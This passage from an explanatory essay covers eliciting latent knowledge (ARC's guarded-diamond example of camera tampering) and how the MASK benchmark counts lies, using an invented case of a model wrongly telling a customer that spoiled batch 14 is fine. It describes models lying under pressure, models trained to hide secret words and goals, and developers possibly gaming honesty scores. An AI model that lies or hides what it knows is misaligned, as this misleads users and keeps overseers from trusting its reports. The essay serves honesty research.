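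For conclusions like the one about batch 14, evaluators could at least avoid forcing every reply into one of two classes. They could measure a detector's errors only on clear cases, such as replies where the model had already written the conclusion and replies where no copy of the model could derive it. They could then report separately how often the detector flags models that had both premises and might have combined them.

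## Eliciting latent knowledge: whether underived consequences count as known

A company deciding whether to sell batch 14 needs the facts more than a verdict on whether its model lied. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows but leaves out of its output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making powerful AI safe. ARC describes the goal as getting models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly when the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it.

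### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Its core is a *predictor*, a model that takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people, but some plans produce such footage only by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake.

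A predictor that correctly predicts footage from a tampered camera must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People can train it only on cases simple enough for them to label correctly, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator checks the points for the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
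- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage.

If a robber takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. The Alignment Research Center announced the work in *ARC's first technical report* and described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues try several ways of making training favour the translator, and for each they describe a case in which it could fail.

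### A covered camera and an open door

Suppose the predictor represents that something covers the camera and that someone opened the door, but doesn't represent that the diamond may be gone. That conclusion follows from these two facts only with the further premise that a diamond in an open, unwatched vault may be gone, which nearly anyone would supply. The question is whether an honest reporter should supply it too.

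A predictor could easily have this gap, because its training rewards only accurate predictions of footage. Once a photograph covers the lens, the footage looks the same wherever the diamond is. In the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano describes latent knowledge as something a system builds up because it helps the system make few errors in training. His example is a video model that infers the positions and speeds of objects to predict the next frame. By that standard, the predictor knows that the lens is covered but may know nothing about where the diamond is.

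Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but they list signs that together strongly suggest that a model knows an answer. One is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this lowers the model's loss. In the example, no feature tracks whether the diamond may be gone. The signs aren't necessary conditions, so the model might still count as knowing that the diamond may be gone. But Christiano and colleagues require only that the reporter not give an answer that the model unambiguously knows is worse than another, so a reporter that said "the diamond is safe" would not clearly fail.

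Christiano and colleagues' account of the direct translator suggests a more demanding standard. The translator computes each human concept as a function of the predictor's variables, which can take substantial computation. In one example, the predictor represents the world as a grid of cells that are alive or dead, while people think in terms of larger objects that move across it. To estimate the chance that an object is in a certain place, the translator searches each possible history of the grid for the matching pattern of cells, then adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. If this counts as translation, combining information about the cover and the door into "the diamond may be gone" could count too. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't specify precisely what these functions should do.

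They also expect that a predictor that makes logical deductions will need no special treatment, because its deductions behave much like its other inferences. But this applies only to deductions the predictor has made. They come closest to discussing ones it hasn't made when they consider asking an AI what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently. They suggest that the AI must in some sense be reasoning about this, but that getting the answers may be "an additional step beyond ELK" (eliciting latent knowledge).

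### The reporter's computing budget

Christiano and colleagues limit computation. A system with a reporter must run in about the same time as one without, and training it must take a similar amount of computation. These limits allow a short inference about the diamond, but not an unlimited search through everything that follows from the predictor's variables.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes a stricter training method that penalises the reporter for the time it takes. This favours a translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, over a human simulator, which has to reason from the footage to a belief. The advantage may disappear if the predictor is very large. A translator might have to read a great many of the predictor's $10^{13}$ variables to answer even a simple question, while the time needed to simulate a person could stay the same.

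A penalty on time would also discourage the reporter from combining the cover with the door, since that takes extra computation. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar problem with a penalty for relying on later parts of the predictor's computation. In their example, a robber rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor has not yet worked out whether the theft will happen. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. It would then answer "safe" before the predictor had computed whether the diamond is stolen.

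### Three targets for a reporter

A reporter could aim to report only what the predictor represents, or also some or all of what follows from it:

| Target | Cost | Failure it permits | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored variables only | Finding and translating the variables | Mentioning the cover and the door but not the danger | Change a variable inside the predictor and see whether the answer changes |
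| Anything derivable within a fixed budget | Translation, plus some reasoning for each question | Missing conclusions just beyond the budget, or presenting the reporter's own reasoning as the predictor's knowledge | Ask for conclusions absent from training, at several budgets, with and without each premise |
| Everything entailed | Unlimited | No omissions, but every real reporter falls short, so hiding a fact looks the same as missing a hard proof | Settle whether each conclusion follows, however long the proof |

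The first target is close to reporting explicit beliefs. This makes it easiest to say whose knowledge the reporter has found, but it allows a reporter to list all the facts that together imply a disaster without mentioning the disaster.

The second target should name a reasoning procedure and count only what that procedure finds with a given amount of computation, so that it doesn't count conclusions the reporter has no way of finding. Setting a separate computation budget for each question also helps. A reporter that looks for dangers without a question to guide it would have to check 499,500 pairs among 1,000 facts, and about 166 million groups of three. If a user asks whether the diamond is safe, the reporter can start with facts about the diamond. But this relies on users asking the right question, and the customer didn't ask it.

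A larger computation budget also makes human simulation easier. A reporter could use the extra computation to predict what a person would believe instead of combining the facts about the cover and the door. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a reporter with more time to reason will be more honest.

The third target again requires logical omniscience. Suppose the predictor represents a robber's encrypted message and the public key the robber used. Together these normally determine the original text, so the reporter would have to break the encryption to count as honest. Christiano and colleagues use encryption as an extreme example of a prohibitively difficult inference. The fixed budget is the most reasonable of the three targets for a vault, since it can require the short step to "the diamond may be gone" without requiring the reporter to break the encryption.

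### What experiments count as latent knowledge

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a simple version of the problem. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 kinds of question to make 96 "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". For addition, the error is to raise the first digit of the sum by one, so a model given "Bob" accepts 25 + 41 = 76. The latent knowledge is the correct answer, which the model doesn't give in that case.

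The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best type of probe scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained to follow Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice's correct answers scored 0.87. The best type therefore recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, it recovered 89 per cent of the difference.

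The question about hemispheres is especially relevant to the diamond. When the prompt asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob answers according to whether it is in the *eastern* hemisphere. His rule doesn't require the city's latitude, yet the best type of probe still recovered 92 per cent of the difference on hard questions. This suggests that a model can represent a fact that its output doesn't depend on, so a predictor might represent where the diamond is even when the camera can't show it. But these models had been fine-tuned to answer the same question correctly as Alice, and the predictor may not have been trained in any comparable way to track a hidden diamond.

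The test questions were new, so a probe could find the right answer to a sum the model had never seen. Still, the models had been trained on every kind of question with correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that probes can find a familiar kind of conclusion in a new case. It doesn't test whether they can find a conclusion that the model could reach only by combining two facts it had learned separately.

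Later, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from example hints. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added models that follow an encoded instruction and models that have learned the user's gender. The training data for the gender models never state the user's gender, but contain 500 questions with answers that fit a man or a woman. All the models also learned to conceal their secrets.

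A smaller model then tried to guess each secret with help from elicitation methods. The best methods, which used only the model's text, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for gender and for the encoded instruction. Methods that examined activations helped less when the model refused a direct question, because it could refuse without using its secret. In those cases, the secret was represented internally in only a fraction of runs. A reporter limited to variables active at that moment would often miss the secret, even though the model applies it in other conversations.

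In these elicitation tests, the researchers asked only for the secret itself. They came closer to asking for an untrained consequence when they checked that the models had learned their secrets. They gave the gender models new two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, and the models did about as well as ones told the gender in the prompt. Like the French translation test, this required combining the secret with other knowledge. But the researchers used ordinary questioning, and the models' training had included tailoring answers to gender.

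*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models instead of models with planted secrets. These models often give false answers about politically sensitive events but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they contain knowledge that their usual answers leave out. The test has 90 questions and over 1,500 facts. Several methods made the answers more truthful, but none removed all the false ones.

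Here, too, the researchers count the facts a model states instead of testing consequences. They took the facts from another model's answers, so a censored model may never have learned some of them. If it does mention a fact, the score doesn't show whether it recalled the fact or worked it out. None of these experiments tests whether a reporter states a conclusion that follows only from separately learned premises, as the batch 14 case requires.

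### Reading a conclusion or working it out

Activation oracles, the closest current equivalent of ARC's reporter, are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that oracles can recover information that fine-tuning put into a model, even when the text the model is processing doesn't contain it. In one example, an oracle revealed both a model's secret word and its goal of getting the user to guess it.

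The main objection to a wide target is that an oracle can also reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. If it reconstructs the temperature of batch 14 and the storage rule, it can conclude that staff must discard the batch, whether or not the original model ever drew that conclusion. The company could get the same result by giving both facts to any competent model. Elicitation would then only help the company reason, and the oracle's answer would not be evidence that the original model had hidden anything.

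*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a different kind of reporter, an alternative persona trained within the model itself, with direct access to the model's internal states. This persona's conclusions are better evidence of what that model can work out, but the persona may still have drawn them only when asked.

The reply to the objection is that users need the dangerous conclusion and may be unable to work it out from the facts that imply it. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a plan repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory, which can be the first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor understands this and puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent. A person who notices the memory access but not its significance puts it at 1 per cent. A reporter that mentioned only the memory access would be accurate but would leave that person almost certain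 that there was no tampering.

Christiano and colleagues point out that if people learn that the footage doesn't show what is really happening, they can reject the plan without knowing anything else. A covered camera is alarming by itself, but people would also need to know the storage rule to be alarmed by a temperature of 12 °C. The case for having the reporter draw conclusions is therefore stronger for batch 14 than for the diamond.

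The reply is right about what users need, but a derived answer is still poor evidence of what the model already knew, as the objection says. A reporter could address both points by marking each answer as "read" or "worked out" and listing the premises of any answer it worked out. The company could then hold back batch 14 in either case, but suspect concealment only if the reporter had read the conclusion from the model.

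Researchers would need to check these labels. They could invent a storage rule, so that the reporter couldn't already know it, and train four copies of a model:

1. One learns directly that staff must discard batch 14.
2. One learns the temperature and the rule from separate documents.
3. One learns only the temperature.
4. One learns only the rule.

The second copy should be a model that can't combine such facts without writing out its reasoning, like those Balesni and colleagues tested. A good reporter would mark the conclusion as "read" for the first copy and "worked out" for the second, and would not report it for the other two. If the reporter found nothing in the first copy, it could have missed the conclusion, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If it marked the conclusion as "read" for both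 the first and second copies, its labels could not show which model already had the conclusion.

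## Honesty scores under different closure rules

A company choosing between models is more likely to look up a published honesty score than to train four copies of each model and question a reporter. The meaning of such a score depends on which beliefs the evaluators attribute to the model.

An accuracy benchmark tests whether a model's beliefs are true, and an honesty benchmark tests whether the model says what it believes. A model that wrongly believes the warehouse stored batch 14 at 5 °C, and so tells a customer that the batch is fine, is inaccurate but honest. If it correctly believes that staff must discard the batch but still tells the customer that the batch is fine, it is accurate but dishonest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure accuracy and honesty separately, because developers had been presenting tests of factual knowledge as tests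 of honesty.

### How MASK works

MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. For an example about batch 14, the evaluators would:

1. Give the model a reason to say something false. They might cast it as a sales assistant who must keep refunds low, then have a customer ask whether batch 14 is fine.
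2. Ask the model three times, in neutral conversations, whether staff must discard batch 14. For yes-or-no propositions like this one, they also ask two indirect questions.
3. Have another language model, the judge, sort each reply into "must discard", "need not discard" or no clear answer.
4. Compare the reply under pressure with the neutral answers. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a reply that contradicts them is a lie. A reply that takes no position is evasive.

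If the neutral answers are missing or inconsistent, the evaluators label the model as having "no belief", and its reply under pressure can't count as a lie. The honesty score is

$$\text{honesty score} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of lies}}{\text{number of examples}}$$

An evasive reply or a "no belief" label therefore raises the score as much as an honest answer does.

Ren and colleagues define a lie as requiring an intent to make someone believe the statement, but they build that intent into the scenarios and don't check for it. The judge also has strict instructions about what counts as a clear answer, so it might class "I know of no reason to discard it" as evasive. The rest of this section therefore assumes that the model told the customer firmly that batch 14 was fine.

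Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated results agreed with their labels 86.4 per cent of the time. After GPT-4o had replied under pressure, they also asked it whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is good evidence for simple facts, which a model only has to recall. It would be weaker evidence for batch 14, because the follow-up question could itself produce the belief.

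### Whether the indirect questions test consequences

The indirect questions seem at first to test closure. Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, describes them on its *MASK* page as a check on "belief coherence". If the answers are logically inconsistent with the direct answer, the model counts as having no belief.

A sample record in Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public version of the benchmark, shows how limited this check is. The direct question is whether a man submitted fraudulent requests for absentee ballots. One indirect question is about the model's thoughts on the case, and the other suggests that the accusations are just political attacks. All three concern the same claim, so they test whether the model's answer stays the same when the question is reworded or leading. To test consequences, an evaluator would ask for the poverty rate in one conversation and whether it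 was above 5 per cent in another. According to Inspect Evals' *Appendix*, its version also skips the indirect questions for examples about statistics and examples whose prompt supplies the facts.

The indirect questions can only rule out attributing a belief to a model. A model that would affirm the temperature of batch 14 and the storage rule, but not the conclusion they entail, will never count as believing it, because nobody asks the model about the premises.

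The direct question can credit the model with more beliefs. In the sample record, the model is told to reason before answering "yes" or "no". If it worked out that staff must discard batch 14, the evaluators would count this as its belief, as they would under von Klinski and colleagues' test. In practice, this closure rule counts whatever the model can derive when asked as its belief.

The prompt supplies the facts in 274 of the public set's examples. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* explains that the evaluators assume the model knows what the prompt states. If a prompt gave the temperature and the rule but not the conclusion, the evaluators would have to decide whether to assume that the model knew the conclusion too.

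### What the scores show

Among ten leading models of early 2025, lie rates ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied even once, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose to 42.1 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60).

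Some later models score much higher. The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 96.28, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking, a 2025 model, has 95.33. But Scale Labs reports that evasion and "no belief" together account for about 25 to 35 per cent of cases across models. If that holds for the top model, subtracting those cases from its score leaves honest answers in only about 61 to 71 per cent of cases.

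Few comparable scores exist for models from 2026. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews results for seven newer models without naming them. Most fit the old pattern, but two were much more honest than expected from their training computation, and were also among the most accurate. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* both include a test called "MASK-Rectified". The name suggests a corrected version, so its results may not be comparable with earlier ones.

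The same model's honesty score can vary with how researchers count its answers. Ren and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B lied in 23.5 per cent of cases, which gives it an honesty score of 76.5. Góral, Winkels and Basart report a MASK honesty of 20.8 for the same model in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). They seem to have counted only openly honest answers, which Ren and colleagues put at 18.8 per cent.

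### "No belief" is a decision about closure

Suppose a model affirms the temperature and the rule every time, but when asked three times whether staff must discard batch 14, it says "yes", "yes" and "no". Under MASK's rules, these inconsistent answers mean it has no belief about this, so it did not lie when it told the customer that the batch was fine. If belief is closed under obvious inference, the model believed that staff had to discard the batch because it believed the premises, so its reply was a lie despite the inconsistent answers.

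Evaluators also have to decide how incoherent a model's answers must be before they attribute no belief to it and so can't count it as lying. If the three answers were "yes", "yes" and "I can't tell", the default setting in Inspect Evals would attribute the belief, because "yes" has a majority. A stricter setting would not, because it allows no unclear answers. Until a correction in March 2026, the software treated unclear answers to the indirect questions as contradictions, which the original benchmark did not do. Some models may therefore have received better honesty scores because of an unclear answer.

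The choice of closure rule matters most for weak models. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so smaller models have fewer beliefs to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest lie rate (13.1 per cent) but also the lowest rate of honest answers (13.9 per cent). In the other 73 per cent of cases it was evasive, refused or had no belief.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
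|---|---|---|
| Honest | 13.9% | 47.6% |
| Lie | 13.1% | 26.6% |
| Honesty score | 86.9 | 73.4 |
| Honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies | 51% | 64% |

Llama is well ahead on MASK's honesty score, but Claude is well ahead on the measure in the last row. A reader suggested that measure in a comment on the online announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it might be unfair to compare models after dropping different examples for each, and that a model that is always evasive should count as never lying. The creator also acknowledged that MASK treats lies of omission as evasion. When Ren and colleagues left out the "no belief" cases, larger models still had lower honesty scores, but the correlation between size and honesty was weaker.

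### One hundred false statements

An invented example shows how much the choice of closure rule can matter. Suppose a model makes 100 false statements under pressure, and each time the truth follows from two premises. Evaluators then ask it neutral questions about the truth and both premises. For simplicity, they treat whatever the model affirms immediately as something it already believed, and they don't check for intent.

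| Neutral answers | Cases | No closure | Closure under what the model can derive | Full closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms the truth at once | 40 | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| Affirms only the premises, but derives the truth when told to reason | 20 | Not a lie | Lie | Lie |
| Affirms only the premises and never derives the truth | 10 | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie |
| Lacks a premise | 30 | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |
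| **Lie rate** | 100 | **40%** | **60%** | **70%** |

The customers received the same 100 false statements in every column. An evaluator whose neutral question allows reasoning, like the one in the sample record, would get 60 per cent if the answers were consistent, while one who demanded an immediate "yes" or "no" would get 40 per cent. Two laboratories could therefore apply different closure rules while thinking they were running the same test.

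Suppose a second model also makes 100 false statements. It immediately affirms the truth in 50 cases and lacks a premise in the other 50. Because it has already drawn every conclusion its premises support, its lie rate is 50 per cent under all three rules. The first model therefore looks more honest than the second without closure, where it has a lie rate of 40 per cent, but less honest under the other two rules, where it has a rate of 60 or 70 per cent.

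We can't tell from published scores how often this happens, because nobody has asked models about the premises behind MASK's propositions. Reasoning seems to affect the scores, but not always in the same direction. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.27 without extended thinking and 82.13 with it, while o3-mini scores 49.73 at low reasoning effort and 46.80 at high effort, a difference within the margin of error. Reasoning can give a model more beliefs to contradict, but it can also change what the model says under pressure.

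### What each rule rewards

Developers have reasons to care about these scores. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses MASK to measure how often the model lies, and reports that training the model to be honest reduced deception. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company had capped the dishonesty rate at 50 per cent. A week after publishing the limit, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9 per cent. The company argued that this wasn't a serious concern because the model was meant for coding. Although the limit didn't stop the release, a developer with such a limit has a motive to meet it with as little effort as possible.

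Without closure, a model's honesty score can improve because the model stops drawing some conclusions from its beliefs. Suppose the developer of the first model trains it to give inconsistent answers to neutral questions in 20 of the 40 cases where it used to affirm the truth. Its lie rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent, though it tells customers the same things as before. The developer need not intend this, since cutting the model's reasoning to save money could have a similar effect. MASK's accuracy score offers some protection because it normally counts "no belief" as an incorrect answer. It is therefore worth checking any model whose honesty score improves while its accuracy drops.

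Full closure removes this incentive, because the lie rate then depends only on whether the model has the premises. But it classes a weak reasoner as a liar. The first model failed to derive the truth in ten cases, and a developer who took those for lies might spend money on honesty training when the model needed to reason better. Under full closure, a model can also get a lower lie rate by having less information. If the company stopped giving the model the temperature logs, the model would no longer have the premise about batch 14, and the same false reply would stop counting as a lie.

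Closure under what a model can derive has a different fault because it penalises developers for improving a model's reasoning. If better training let the first model derive the truth in the remaining ten cases, its lie rate would rise from 60 to 70 per cent, even if it made no more false statements.

### Reporting several rates

Evaluators could publish all three lie rates, together with the shares of honest, evasive and "no belief" cases. For the first model, the gap between 40 and 60 per cent would show that many of its false statements came from failing to draw conclusions it could have drawn. The company might prevent some of these by having the model reason before it replies. The gap between 60 and 70 per cent would point to inferences the model can't make.

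Separate rates would also make claims of improvement easier to interpret. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) raised Llama 3.3 70B's MASK honesty score from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent by adjusting its activations as it generated text. A rise like that could come from replacing lies with either honest answers or evasions, and the difference would matter a lot to a customer.

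The main drawback is the extra questions. In Inspect Evals, a full MASK example takes 12 calls to a language model: one reply under pressure, three direct answers, two indirect answers and a judgement on each. Asking three times about each of two premises, and three times for the conclusion without reasoning, would add nine answers and nine judgements, for a total of 30 calls. With five premises, the total would be 48.

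People would also have to decide which premises to test, because the same conclusion can follow from many sets of premises, and a model that lacks one set may have another. With only 100 false statements, a rate of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. A developer could still advertise whichever rate looked best, so a company that sets a limit should say in advance which rate it applies to.

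### Agreement across contexts

The "no belief" label is also crude. It can treat a model that gives the same answer nearly every time like one that guesses. In August 2026, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, proposed a measure that comes in degrees. They treat a model as a mixture of views, where each view $v$ marks simple statements true or false and has a probability $P(v)$. The probability that a prompt $f$ entails a response $g$ is then

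$$P(f \models g) = 1 - \sum_{v:\ f \text{ true},\ g \text{ false}} P(v)$$

Let $f$ be "the warehouse stored batch 14 at 12 °C" and $g$ be "staff must discard batch 14". Suppose views that include both $f$ and the storage rule have a total probability of 0.6, views that include $f$ but not the rule have 0.3, and views on which $f$ is false have 0.1. If there is no other reason to discard the batch, $f$ is true and $g$ is false only in the second group, so the result is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$.

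This definition has two odd features. A view that rejects the temperature counts in favour of the entailment, so a model almost certain the reading was wrong would get a result close to 1 for any response. Each view is also logically omniscient, like a fragment in Stalnaker's theory, so a prompt that states the axioms entails the theorem $T$ with probability 1.

Wu and colleagues don't try to calculate this probability. They treat different contexts as samples from different views and measure whether the model's answers agree across them. To vary the context, they put a sentence on the same topic, but with no bearing on the answer, in front of the question. For example, a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. They collect 30 answers with and without such sentences, then compute

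$$\text{C3} = 1 - \text{distance between the two sets of answers}$$

where C3 stands for cross-contextual consistency and the distance runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model says "discard" in 27 of 30 answers to the plain question and in 15 of 30 after an irrelevant sentence. If the distance is simply the difference between those shares, it is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and C3 is 0.6. Wu and colleagues normally use a more complicated distance that also works for long answers.

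They call an answer with a high score more *credible*, and their results give this some support. Across 16 models, C3 scored 0.917 at ranking correct answers above wrong ones on simple arithmetic problems, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement among repeated answers to an unchanged prompt scored 0.861. On a hard test of factual knowledge, C3 scored 0.823 and agreement among repeated answers scored 0.792. On high-school statistics, C3 scored only 0.597, partly because the models often gave the same wrong answer in every context.

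That last result seriously limits C3 as a measure of honesty. A model that always missed the conclusion about batch 14 would score as highly as one that always drew it, and so would a model that told the same lie in every context. C3 would be more useful as a replacement for the yes-or-no decision about "no belief". Evaluators could measure it separately for the temperature, the rule and the conclusion. If a model scored high on both premises by consistently answering "yes", but low on the conclusion, that would suggest it draws the conclusion in some contexts but not others. To find out whether it does so in reply to a customer's message, evaluators would have to vary more than an irrelevant opening sentence. For example, they could ask the same question in an employee's conversation and in a customer's.
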